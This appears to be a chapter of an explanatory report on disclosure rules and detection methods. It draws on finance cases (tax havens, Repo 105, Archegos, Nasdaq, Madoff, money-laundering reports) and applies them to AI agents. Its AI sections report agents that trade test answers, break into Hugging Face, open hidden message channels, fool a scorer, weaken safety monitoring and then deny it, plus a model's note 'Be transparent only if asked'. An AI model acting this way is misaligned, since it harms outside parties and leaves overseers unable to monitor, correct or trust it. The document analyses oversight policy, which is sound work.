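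### Treaties that moved the money

In April 2009, the G20 group of large economies threatened sanctions against tax havens that refused to share bank information. To comply, each haven had to sign at least 12 treaties. Havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, and the G20 declared the era of bank secrecy over.

Under the treaties, countries exchanged bank information on request. France could ask Switzerland about a French taxpayer's account only if it named the taxpayer and already had a documented suspicion. It couldn't ask for a list of French residents with Swiss accounts. *The End of Bank Secrecy* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) points out that the United States made only 894 requests under its treaties from 2006 to 2010, while a single Swiss bank admitted having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

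Johannesen and Zucman obtained confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. The data showed how much the residents of each country had deposited in each of 13 havens, every quarter from late 2003 to mid-2011. They could therefore follow French deposits in Switzerland before and after the two countries agreed to share information, and compare them with deposits that no treaty covered.

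After a country signed a treaty with a haven, its residents' deposits there were about 11 per cent lower than if they had followed the trend in deposits not covered by a treaty. But total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion. Each further treaty a country signed was associated with a rise of about 1.2 per cent in its residents' deposits in each haven it had no treaty with, and no rise in havens where it had one. Between 2007 and 2011, deposits grew by 60 per cent in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the official standard, and fell by 15 per cent in Guernsey, which signed 19.

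The shifting also means that the 11 per cent may overstate the fall in covered havens, because uncovered havens gained some of the money that left. If deposits fall by 5 per cent in covered havens and rise by 6 per cent in uncovered ones, the gap is about 10 per cent, twice the actual fall. Johannesen and Zucman still found a significant fall in covered deposits when they allowed for this.

A correction in the other direction is probably larger. Companies also keep money in havens for reasons the treaties don't affect, and the researchers assume that tax evaders own only about half of the deposits. If so, evaders' deposits fell by roughly 22 per cent relative to deposits not covered by a treaty. Even then, most of the evaders' money stayed where it was, probably because they thought the treaties had barely changed their chance of getting caught.

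Whether evaders noticed a legal change seems to have mattered as much as its content. Some havens began sharing information by signing a new treaty, and others by changing their banking laws so that an old treaty took effect. The two steps were legally equivalent, but deposits fell after the new treaties, which made the news, and not measurably after the less publicized changes in domestic law. In the earlier migration condition, p is the evader's estimate of the chance of detection, and an announcement can change that estimate more than a legal power does.

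A well-known French case shows the reasoning of someone who did notice. After France and Switzerland amended their treaty, one of France's richest people discussed her two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million, with her wealth manager. He thought it was too risky to leave the money there or bring it home, so he suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, which had no such agreement with France. She brought the money back only after secret recordings of their conversations became public.

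The G20's target made this kind of move easier. A haven that had signed 12 treaties was off the blacklist and had a reason to stop there, since it would lose deposits with every additional treaty. Almost a third of havens' treaties in 2009 were with other havens, and these did nothing for the countries that were losing tax. Johannesen and Zucman conclude that a single agreement among all countries would work better than hundreds of separate ones.

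### From requests to automatic reports

Governments later built something close to that. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in 2014, banks must find out where each account holder is resident for tax. Every year they report the balances and income of foreign clients to their own government, which passes the data to each client's home country. France, for example, no longer has to suspect or name someone before it learns of their account in Singapore. Exchanges began in 2017, and more than 100 jurisdictions now take part.

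The standard also addresses the use of shell companies to hide ownership, a loophole that the treaties left open. Almost a quarter of the deposits in the Johannesen and Zucman data belonged, on paper, to residents of other havens, which reflects how widely shell companies were used. If a French saver owned a Panamanian company that owned a Swiss account, the money was recorded as Panamanian. The standard requires banks to identify and report the person who controls such a company.

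Deposits in havens fell after automatic exchange of account information began. That is a better result than deposits moving from Guernsey to Cyprus, but it doesn't show how much of the money its owners declared. The original standard covers financial accounts but not real estate, so someone could close a Swiss account and buy a flat in London. Deposits would fall whether owners declared the money or moved it into property. To tell which happened, researchers need property records that name the true owner, or tax returns that show new foreign income.

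The United States is another gap. Under its separate system, it receives more information about Americans' foreign accounts than it sends abroad about foreigners' accounts in the United States.

Crypto-assets opened a further gap, because a person can hold bitcoin without a bank. The OECD has extended automatic reporting to crypto exchanges and brokers, and tax authorities are due to start sharing the data in 2027. Someone who keeps their own coins and never uses an exchange or broker has no intermediary to report them. But they will usually need one to turn the coins into ordinary money, and they can be reported then.

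### Why a bank's report is worth more than its client's

French residents have to declare foreign income whether or not a treaty exists, but the duty does little if nobody can check whether they comply. Johannesen and Zucman also had data on the income that European owners of Swiss accounts chose to declare, and found no sign that the treaties made them more honest. When a French household keeps its money in a French bank, by contrast, the bank reports the income to the tax office, so the household gains nothing by leaving it off the tax return.

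The bank's report works better for two reasons. The bank saves no tax when its client lies, so it has less to gain from lying too. And the tax office now has two reports of the same income, which it can compare by computer.

Suppose the purchasing firm asked its steel suppliers for a monthly list of orders. An agent that had split a $120,000 order among three plants might leave the split out of its own report. The supplier would have no particular reason to hide it, and its list would show three orders of $40,000 for the same steel on the same day.

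A supplier has reason to keep quiet if it values the agents' business more than the firm's goodwill. The Swiss bank with 19,000 undeclared clients was also a third party, and it earned fees from their secrecy. If an intermediary has a duty to report, the penalty for failing to do so needs to exceed what it earns by keeping quiet.

### Tidying up before the reporting date

A true report can still mislead if the firm knows when outsiders will check. The investment bank Lehman Brothers, for example, used a method called Repo 105 to appear less indebted at the end of each quarter.

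In an ordinary repo, a bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later at a slightly higher price. This is effectively a loan, and the securities stay on the bank's balance sheet. Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105 per cent of the cash, a larger margin than usual, and relied on an accounting rule that let it record the deal as a sale. It used the cash to pay off other debts before the quarter ended, then borrowed again a few days into the new quarter to buy the securities back.

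A hypothetical bank with $400 billion of assets and $20 billion of equity has a leverage ratio of 20. If it treats $40 billion of repos as sales and repays debt with the cash, it reports about $360 billion of assets and a ratio of 18. When it buys the assets back a week later, the ratio returns to 20. The court-appointed examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy found that Lehman had taken about $50 billion off its balance sheet this way at the end of its second quarter of 2008, less than four months before it failed.

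Lehman also moved these deals to London. It couldn't get an American law firm to confirm that they were true sales, so it ran them through its affiliate there, relying on an opinion under English law.

Banks can lower their reported leverage without any doubtful accounting by borrowing less on the days they report. Under the leverage ratio introduced after the financial crisis, many European banks reported their position on the last day of the quarter, while large American banks reported an average over the quarter. European banks' borrowing in the US repo market regularly dropped at the end of a quarter and came back within days, so the figures they reported were correct for that day but not typical of the quarter.

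Reporting a quarterly average removes most of the benefit of shrinking the balance for a few days. If the hypothetical bank removes its $40 billion for three days in a 90-day quarter, the average falls by only $1.3 billion. Checking at random times has a similar effect, as with the Nasdaq traders who never knew when they were being recorded. If the purchasing firm's compliance officer read the shared document only on the last day of each month, agents could clear out old notes beforehand and leave her little to find.

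### The investor who owned no shares

A disclosure duty can also fail because it applies to one legal form and investors can take the same position through another. In the United States, an investor who acquires more than 5 per cent of a listed company's shares generally must disclose it publicly. Archegos, a firm that managed the investor Bill Hwang's fortune, built much larger positions through contracts called total return swaps.

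In such a swap, the bank pays the client any gain on a share, and the client pays the bank any loss plus a fee. The client puts down only part of the share's value as security. The bank typically buys the share to protect itself, so public filings list the bank as the holder. An investor with swaps at four banks, each on 4 per cent of a company, stands to gain or lose as much as the owner of 16 per cent. The public sees four banks with modest stakes, and each bank knows about its own 4 per cent but not the other 12.

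In March 2021, Archegos couldn't pay its banks after a fall in some of the shares it had bet on. The banks rushed to sell the same shares at the same time and lost more than $10 billion between them, about $5.5 billion of it at Credit Suisse.

The banks had asked Archegos about its positions elsewhere, and it misled them. A jury convicted its founder, Bill Hwang, of fraud for this in 2024. The episode therefore involved both a gap in public disclosure and false statements to the banks. Each bank had accurate records of its own trades with Archegos, but nobody could combine them to see the total. US rules requiring dealers to report such swaps to a central data store took effect in November 2021, eight months after Archegos collapsed.

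### OpenAI's silence about the wiki

Disclosure duties for AI developers are much newer. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but it said nothing about the agents that had traded test answers on the German wiki until Reuters reported it on 4 September. Reuters wrote that the company's leaders had known for weeks. According to Nolan, unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, and OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so.

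SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day and acknowledged not having disclosed it. In its defence, OpenAI said it had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security breach, which had an established disclosure procedure. It regarded the wiki episode as misalignment, meaning that a model had pursued something its developers didn't intend, and said the industry had no standard for reporting such cases.

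The distinction is reasonable, but OpenAI was the one applying it. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked the company in writing whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, says it refused to answer. OpenAI may have honestly believed that the event belonged in a research paper and also found that belief convenient.

The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* adds that OpenAI had signed one reporting standard, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But that code covers security breaches and serious harm, and a dormant wiki full of agents' notes doesn't fit either category well.

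### What OpenAI now promises to report

On 16 September, the company published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it labels voluntary. It covers misalignment that OpenAI sees in training, testing or use. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the procedure:

1. Any employee can flag a suspected case.
2. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks.
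3. If the case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI publishes it within six business days. If it needs a minor investigation, the limit is 12.
4. Larger investigations take longer. These are generally complex cases that involve third parties.
5. An employee who thinks the reviewers were wrong to withhold a case can take it to senior leadership.

OpenAI says it leans towards publishing even when it isn't sure a case matters. It may also publish a notice before an investigation ends, though security concerns, legal duties or an affected company's need to fix a flaw can delay the details.

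The wiki would probably have gone on the slow track, since it belonged to somebody else. That track makes sense, because announcing that agents have found a way into another company's server before that company has closed it would help the next intruder. But it also makes the deadline loosest when an outsider has been affected, so the framework might not have brought the wiki to light any sooner.

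Two of the first six cases concerned unsanctioned channels. In one, models in separate training runs used the Artifactory server to exchange requests and answers. In the other, agents told to use only local files couldn't open each other's files, so they put a workbook on public file-hosting sites. In a third case, a model left notes for its own later use. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) quotes one note, "Be transparent only if asked."

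The earliest behaviour in the six reports dates from October 2025, 11 months before publication. A six-day limit on publishing does not shorten the months before anyone notices or flags a case.

OpenAI has kept disclosing incidents. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counted 19 cases by 16 October, most from May or June. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that four days later OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

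This is more than the public had before, and some of it is embarrassing, so OpenAI can't be publishing only flattering cases. But the count is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave, because it depends on how hard staff look and what the reviewers choose to release. Forlini points out that OpenAI can still withhold cases. Publishing them also makes OpenAI look worse than a rival that publishes nothing.

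### Would any law have compelled a report?

California, New York and the European Union all have laws that require incident reporting. None of these laws specifically addresses channels between agents, so such a channel must be reported only if it leads to an incident that the laws do list.

| Rule | What sets it off | Deadline | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Behaviour that OpenAI judges to be misalignment | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | The public |
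| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, sooner if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | The state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice | Serious security breaches and serious harm | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |

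A California State Assembly summary lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury, one after a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) are stolen and the other after a developer loses control of a model. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

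Only the fourth might cover a hidden channel. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that asks for a protein file on a shared server does not deceive anyone. The agents that worked to fool a scorer and the two that weakened OpenAI's monitoring come closer to qualifying, but it would be hard to prove that either group raised the risk of a catastrophe.

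The state has taken a narrow view so far. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), it said that even the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the threshold. Hundreds of agents broke into another company in that attack, so the message board they used certainly wouldn't meet the threshold either.

A report of a qualifying incident would contain little information. The California Legislature asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that officials can pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government.

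**New York's law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.** *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* highlights the law's 72-hour deadline as a difference from California's. Otherwise, the state amended the law to match California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A faster deadline makes no difference to an event that the definition leaves out. But the new law gives rule-making power to a financial regulator, which has long experience of firms that redesign products to escape a definition.

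**The European Union** has the broadest duty of the three. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice sets the deadlines in days. The attack on Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, but the wiki doesn't. Even so, Nolan writes that the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki. OpenAI may have decided that the law required the report, or sent it as a precaution. The Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether it came before the newspaper coverage.

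If the report did come first, regulators in Brussels knew about the wiki while the moderator who had spent June deleting its pages had no official explanation. Confidential reports can help a regulator see a pattern across companies, but they don't warn the owners of similar websites.

All these duties fall on the companies that develop large models. The purchasing firm in the running example only uses agents, so it wouldn't have to tell California or New York that its agents had been splitting orders in a shared document. If the firm's logs were the only evidence, the developer might never find out.

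### Pressure to widen the rules

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A company that already discloses its failures has a commercial reason to want its rivals to do the same, though that doesn't make the request a bad one. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, also wants legislators to expand the existing laws so that the public hears about the next incident, whichever company it comes from.

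California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on 9 September that deal with auditing rather than reporting. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems. The other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own regime before national and international standards had settled. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up AI safety regulations, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

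None of this settles what a developer must report. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53 and similar laws, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They see the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules. A narrow definition of a serious incident would limit that evidence, because developers wouldn't have to report near misses.

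If the definition were widened so that every stray file counted as an incident, a developer that runs thousands of agents at once might send hundreds of reports a week. The Office of Emergency Services would then have too few people to read them, as the purchasing firm did with its log. A rule could instead require immediate reports when agents affect an outsider's system and a periodic summary of all other incidents. The regulator could ask to see a random sample of the summarized incidents in full.

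### Who reports, when, and who can check

The AI rules rely on the developer to report on itself, like the French taxpayer with a Swiss account, whereas under automatic tax exchange a bank reports on its client. The developer also decides which category an event belongs to, and the wiki stayed private because of the category OpenAI chose.

Third parties may see signs of hidden activity. The wiki had a moderator and an edit history, Hugging Face had its own security staff, and cloud companies can see which customers' machines send traffic where. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. California and New York both let members of the public report a critical safety incident; IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* describes the New York provision. But the wiki's moderator saw only a flood of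 strange edits, and he probably didn't know whose agents made them or that a California state office might be interested.

The Artifactory boards were on OpenAI's own server and had no outside witnesses. The public knows about them because OpenAI and the investigators it invited chose to describe them. If disclosure becomes burdensome, a developer has more reason to keep its agents away from public websites. That would benefit the websites, but the agents' remaining channels would be visible only to the developer.

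Lehman's trick wouldn't work under the AI rules, because incidents have no fixed reporting date that a developer can prepare for. But the deadline depends on when the developer learns of the incident. California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, and the EU code's starts when it becomes aware of one. OpenAI didn't run its monitors on the tests behind the Hugging Face attack, so for days it had nothing to report. Unless the law also requires monitoring, a developer can postpone its deadline indefinitely by switching its monitors off, whereas a bank's annual tax report is due even if the bank hasn't looked at its clients' balances.

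## Which detection methods found activity that had moved?

A firm may not have looked for hidden activity, or may not want to report what it found. Overseers can look for it themselves without reading the participants' messages. They can test prices for odd patterns, compare a firm's records with someone else's, encourage insiders to talk, or make intermediaries such as banks report anything suspicious.

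### The missing eighths

In the early 1990s, dealers quoted most US stocks in eighths of a dollar (12.5 cents). *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and found that 70 of them, including Apple, had almost no quotes on odd eighths such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. Trading activity and the other usual influences on dealers' prices didn't explain why.

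If a dealer were equally likely to use any eighth, the chance of 20 independent quotes all falling on even eighths would be about one in a million (0.5²⁰). People like round numbers, so suppose 70 per cent of quotes would be even anyway. The chance would then be about 1 in 1,250 (0.7²⁰), and for 100 quotes it would be practically zero. These odds overstate the evidence because dealers watch one another, so real quotes aren't independent. But dealers posted hundreds of thousands of quotes, which makes luck a poor explanation.

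The missing eighths mattered because they kept trading expensive. The Department of Justice gave an example with three dealers:

| Dealer | Buys at | Sells at |
|---|---|---|
| A | $19.50 | $20.25 |
| B | $19.75 | $20.50 |
| C | $20.00 | $20.75 |

An investor can sell to C at $20 and buy from A at $20.25, so the market's spread is 25 cents. If A wanted to sell and lowered both its prices by an eighth, the spread would halve, and someone buying 1,000 shares would save $125. The dealers' convention ruled this out because a dealer whose own two prices were 75 cents or more apart was not supposed to use odd eighths. A would first have to bring its own prices closer together and might then have to buy shares it didn't want.

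Newspapers reported the finding on 26 May 1994. A companion paper by Christie, Schultz and Jeffrey Harris found that spreads fell immediately in four of the five most heavily traded of the 70 stocks. *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?* (Benston, 2007) describes that paper but also cites four studies that found no such reaction in the other stocks.

Later evidence tied the missing odd eighths more closely to wide spreads. Christie and Schultz (1999), in *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks*, studied 67 stocks in which dealers started quoting in odd eighths and 58 in which they stopped. The switch often took no more than a day, and spreads changed dramatically with it, though the cost of trading a stock seldom changes that fast.

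### Why a strange pattern isn't proof

Several economists thought the pattern had an innocent cause. Benston pointed out that Nasdaq dealers had to honour their quotes for at least 1,000 shares, which gave them reason to quote wide spreads on risky stocks. He added that people tend to round large numbers. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* offers another explanation, preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer who matches the best price. A dealer who quotes a better price may then win little extra business. The Financial Economists Roundtable, a group of senior academics, doubted that Nasdaq dealers could sustain collusion.

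Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, used 472 stocks that had moved from Nasdaq to another exchange to test whether high costs explained the wide spreads. If they did, the spreads should have stayed wide after the move. According to Benston's summary, spreads instead fell sharply for stocks that dealers had quoted in even eighths, but not for the others.

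Benston repeated the test on a larger sample and traced the difference to a few thinly traded stocks with spreads of $1.50 or more. Barclay was a consultant to the investors suing the dealers, and Benston had once reviewed the original research for the NASD, the dealers' supervisory body. Benston says nobody outside his university supported his later paper, which the *Journal of Financial Economics* rejected.

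The Department of Justice called the matching quotes "some--but not conclusive--evidence" of an illegal agreement. Under its settlement, parallel conduct alone could not establish a violation of the terms. The stronger evidence came from testimony and from taped calls in which traders scolded one another. The department also found that dealers traded the same stocks in eighths with each other on Instinet, a separate electronic system, which showed that they could use the finer prices. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) later found that dealers used odd price steps more often when they could quote anonymously, which suggests that fear of retaliation had held them back.

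Even a good screen can raise more false alarms than real ones if collusion is rare. For example, if 20 of 1,000 markets contain a cartel, a screen that flags 90 per cent of the cartels and 5 per cent of the honest markets would pick out 18 cartels and 49 honest markets, so nearly three in four alarms would be false.

Screens for manipulation of LIBOR have a similar weakness. Banks set this benchmark by estimating each day what they would pay to borrow from other banks. During a financial crisis, a bank had a reason to report a low rate because a high one made it look weak. An analyst can compare each bank's estimate with the price of insurance against its default. If one bank costs half a percentage point more to insure than another, but both claim they can borrow at 2.8 per cent, the riskier bank's estimate looks too low.

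That still wouldn't show that the two banks had agreed on anything, because each had its own reason to look safe. The bank might even have given an honest estimate, if it had borrowed little that week and had to guess. An investigator would need other evidence, such as messages between the banks, to tell these explanations apart.

### The check Madoff expected

Bernard Madoff told clients that he was investing their money in shares of large US companies and in options. But he was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. His account statements were false, but regulators had access to records that he didn't write.

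One set belonged to the Depository Trust Company, which records how many shares each financial firm holds. Consultants for the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) made the comparison after the scheme had collapsed:

| What they compared | Madoff's paperwork for clients | Outside record for his whole firm |
|---|---|---|
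| Shares held in 14 large companies, 26 January 2005 | 35,682,300, for one client fund | 90,200, at the depository |
| Oracle shares traded, 14 March 2005 | 1,643,600, for two client funds | About 136,850, reported to Nasdaq |

The paperwork for one fund showed almost 400 times as many shares as the depository held for Madoff's entire firm. The depository held 90,200, and most of those probably belonged to his separate dealer business.

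The check was incomplete because the US records left out trades in Europe, where Madoff said he traded for some clients before the American markets opened. But few people traded large US stocks in Europe at that hour, so he could hardly have bought so many there. The mismatch would have given examiners a strong reason to ask European regulators and custodians for their records too.

SEC staff came close to making the comparison several times. Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, gives the inspector general's account of what went wrong:

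- In 1992, examiners wanted the depository's records but got them from Madoff instead of from the depository.
- For an examination carried out mainly in 2004, staff drafted a request to the NASD for trading data. They never sent it, saying that the data would take too long to review.
- In 2005, a financial institution that Madoff had named as clearing his trades replied that his account showed no activity for the period in question. The official who received the reply didn't follow it up.
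- In a later investigation, staff asked the NASD whether Madoff held any options on a particular date. They learned that he held none and took no further steps.

The staff had also defined the problem too narrowly. The 2004 and 2005 examinations both focused on whether Madoff was trading ahead of his clients, which assumes that he was trading. The two teams worked in different offices, and one learned about the other from Madoff.

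Madoff expected a call to the depository to expose him. "I thought it was the end, game over," he told investigators, according to the ABA Journal. The SEC never made the call, and its unfinished examinations helped him, because he could tell hesitant investors that the SEC had looked at his firm. The investors couldn't check for themselves, since they had no access to the trading records that the SEC could request.

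The depository was a chokepoint, a service that an activity must pass through wherever it takes place. Genuine US share purchases for Madoff's clients would have appeared there, whatever he wrote on their statements. A chokepoint can also reveal activity that a firm leaves out of its records. For example, a supplier's list might show three orders, all for the same steel, that the purchasing agents never mentioned.

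### People who already know

An insider can describe an arrangement that leaves no mark in prices or outside records. Outsiders who understand a market well can also notice that something is wrong. The SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008. One, submitted in several versions, listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". Another came from a hedge fund manager who doubted that Madoff could be trading as many options as he claimed.

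In March 2008, a source who had already written to the SEC added that Madoff kept two sets of records, the more interesting one on a computer he always carried. Screening prices could not have revealed this. But a tip helps only if someone acts on it, and according to Kotz, enforcement staff turned down further evidence from the person who had sent the list of 30 warning signs.

Insiders may also stay silent to protect their jobs or because they share in the profits. Rewards can give them a reason to speak. FREE Policy Brief's *Sanctions Enforcement and Money Laundering* proposes paying whistleblowers whose information lets governments seize assets. The brief presents this as a way around the existing anti-money-laundering system, which critics widely regard as ineffective.

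Competition authorities offer cartel members a different reward. Under a typical leniency policy, only the first member to confess escapes the penalty. Suppose a cartel has two firms. If neither confesses, each expects another $10 million of profit but faces a 10 per cent chance that the authority will discover the cartel and fine it $30 million. Silence is therefore worth $10 million − (0.10 × $30 million), or $7 million, to each firm. If one firm confesses first, it gives up the profit but pays no fine, while its rival loses the profit and pays the full fine.

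Let q be the chance that the rival is about to confess. Silence is better than confessing only if

7(1 − q) − 30q > 0

This holds when q is below about 19 per cent. A firm that trusts its partner stays quiet, so leniency alone may not break a stable cartel. But a visible investigation, even one with little evidence, can make each firm wonder whether the other has already called a lawyer.

The number of confessions is a poor measure of how well a leniency policy works. Confessions may rise because detection has improved or more firms are colluding, and may fall because leniency has deterred new cartels or members have learned to trust one another. An evaluator would need to know how the number of cartels changed, including undiscovered ones.

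Leaks give outsiders access to internal records without requiring an insider to testify. The Panama Papers, which journalists began publishing in 2016, came from a law firm that set up offshore companies. Such files can show who is behind a shell company, which the bank data that Johannesen and Zucman used could not.

But leaked files cover only the clients of the firm they came from, and tax offices can't control when leaks happen. Owning an offshore company also isn't necessarily illegal, so tax offices still have to compare the names with tax returns.

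### When banks report too much

Governments can require banks to report on their customers, so that detection doesn't depend on volunteers. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Criminals evade this rule by breaking large sums into smaller deposits, much as the purchasing agents split their steel orders to avoid needing a signature.

In 1996, the United States therefore added the suspicious activity report, which a bank files when a transaction of any size looks suspicious. Several deposits just under $10,000 might qualify. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, explains that officials left "suspicious" vague so that criminals couldn't learn the rule and avoid triggering it.

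The vagueness also leaves banks unsure what to report, and Takáts argues that the penalties lead them to report too much. A bank risks a fine for not reporting a transaction that later turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent customer. In 2004, for example, AmSouth Bank had to pay $50 million and Riggs Bank $25 million for failing to file reports.

His model starts with a bank that checks each transaction and gets either a warning or an all-clear. Let α be the share of transactions that are laundering, and δ the chance that the check gives the right answer. The chance that a transaction is laundering is then

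- after a warning: αδ / (1 − α − δ + 2αδ)
- after an all-clear: α(1 − δ) / (α + δ − 2αδ)

Suppose that 2 per cent of transactions are laundering and the check is right 90 per cent of the time. A flagged transaction then has a 15.5 per cent chance of being laundering, and a cleared one has a chance of about 0.23 per cent. If the bank reports only the flagged transactions, 10,000 transactions produce 1,160 reports, 180 of which concern laundering. If it reports all 10,000, 2 per cent of the reports concern laundering, so they are no more useful to the authorities than transactions picked at random.

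The size of the fine determines which of these the bank does. In a simplified version with invented costs, each report costs the bank $50, and investigators uncover 10 per cent of the laundering that it doesn't report. The bank will report a transaction if

fine × chance of laundering × 0.10 > $50

When the fine is below about $3,200, it reports nothing. Between about $3,200 and $221,000, it reports only the warnings, which is what the authorities want. Above $221,000, it saves money by reporting everything.

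Takáts therefore recommends lower fines, and perhaps a fee for each report to discourage banks from filing weak ones. He also argues that fines should be lower for more harmful kinds of laundering, because governments investigate those crimes harder and a bank that doesn't report them is already more likely to get caught. If investigators in the example uncovered 20 per cent of unreported laundering, a fine of about $110,500 would be enough to make the bank report everything.

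The US record up to 2006 fits the model. Fines rose, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, and banks filed more reports, but money laundering prosecutions fell. Estimates of the amount of money laundered stayed about the same. Prosecutors might have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, though, so the trend doesn't show that the extra reports were useless.

Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, report that the United States and Europe gave banks more discretion partly to reduce over-reporting. In most countries, though not the Netherlands, banks filed more reports anyway and the quality of the information fell.

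*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used data from Italian authorities to compare banks' reports before and after inspections. Banks filed more reports afterwards, particularly if the inspection led to further action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This may be because inspectors can examine how a bank decides what to report, whereas a fine for a missed case encourages it to report anything doubtful.

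### Which methods work when the channel is out of sight?

The list below ranks the methods by how much an overseer can rely on them without seeing the channel, starting with the most reliable. The order is a judgment based on these cases, since nobody has tested all the methods on the same hidden activity.

| Rank | Method | Does it work if the overseer can't see the channel? | Main source of error |
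|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matching independent records | Yes, if the activity passes through a chokepoint | Legitimate activity that the outside record leaves out |
| 2 | Screens | Yes, if the activity changes prices or other visible outcomes | Innocent causes of the same pattern |
| 3 | Insiders and leaks | Yes, if somebody who knows comes forward | Silence, false accusations and partial files |
| 4 | Mass reporting of suspicions | Only if the intermediary can see part of the activity | Too many weak reports |
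| 5 | Sampling conversations | No | Conversations on other channels |

Record matching ranks first because an overseer can start it at any time and the result is hard to explain away. Insiders may know more than any database contains, but the overseer has to wait for them to come forward. Mass reporting is weaker because banks can't see money that moves through informal networks without a proper paper trail. The recordings of Nasdaq traders covered only their desk phones. Searching for repeated text led investigators from one wiki to others in 2026, but it is also limited because they must be able to read what the participants wrote.

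The ranking can change with the kind of wrongdoing. Matching records would have done little to catch the Nasdaq dealers, because their trades were real and the problem was how they set prices. A screen worked better there, and the traders' own words then helped explain the pattern. In Madoff's case, the people who complained had already noticed that his returns were too steady and his options trades too large for the market. The SEC needed to compare his statements with the depository's records, which it had the authority to request.

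## Which lessons from finance carry over to AI agents?

The purchasing firm could copy much of what worked in finance. It could compare its suppliers' lists with its agents' orders, sample messages at random and screen bids for odd patterns. But regulators developed these methods for people and companies, and AI agents differ from both in some ways that make oversight harder.

### How agents differ from banks and traders

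Agents can move to new channels with almost no effort or expense. In finance, rules tended to hold where leaving was expensive. Dealers needed trading desks in Europe to take their euro swaps out of reach of US rules, and a bank that wanted a conduit had to set up a company and find investors. OpenAI's agents had a new message board within a day of resuming tests on a fresh server. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an account by one of the outside investigators, adds that the agents used several platforms in that incident alone, and that the main board wasn't their first. Closing channels one at a time is therefore unlikely to work.

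An operator can make it harder for its agents to leave monitored channels, though, because it controls what they can reach. US regulators couldn't stop banks from having a London office, but the purchasing firm can limit its agents to a list of approved services. The list has to be short, since agents can use any service that stores text to leave each other messages.

Agents also own no money and don't fear prison. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) translates fines and bans into lower training scores, loss of tools and exclusion from a market. It cites simulations in which pricing programs colluded less as the penalty in their training grew, until collusion almost vanished. Penalties imposed after training are easier to escape. A developer could change a banned model by 1 per cent and release it under a new name, and nobody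 has settled how much a model must change before it counts as a different one. Penalising the operator makes more sense, because an operator can't shed a bad record so easily.

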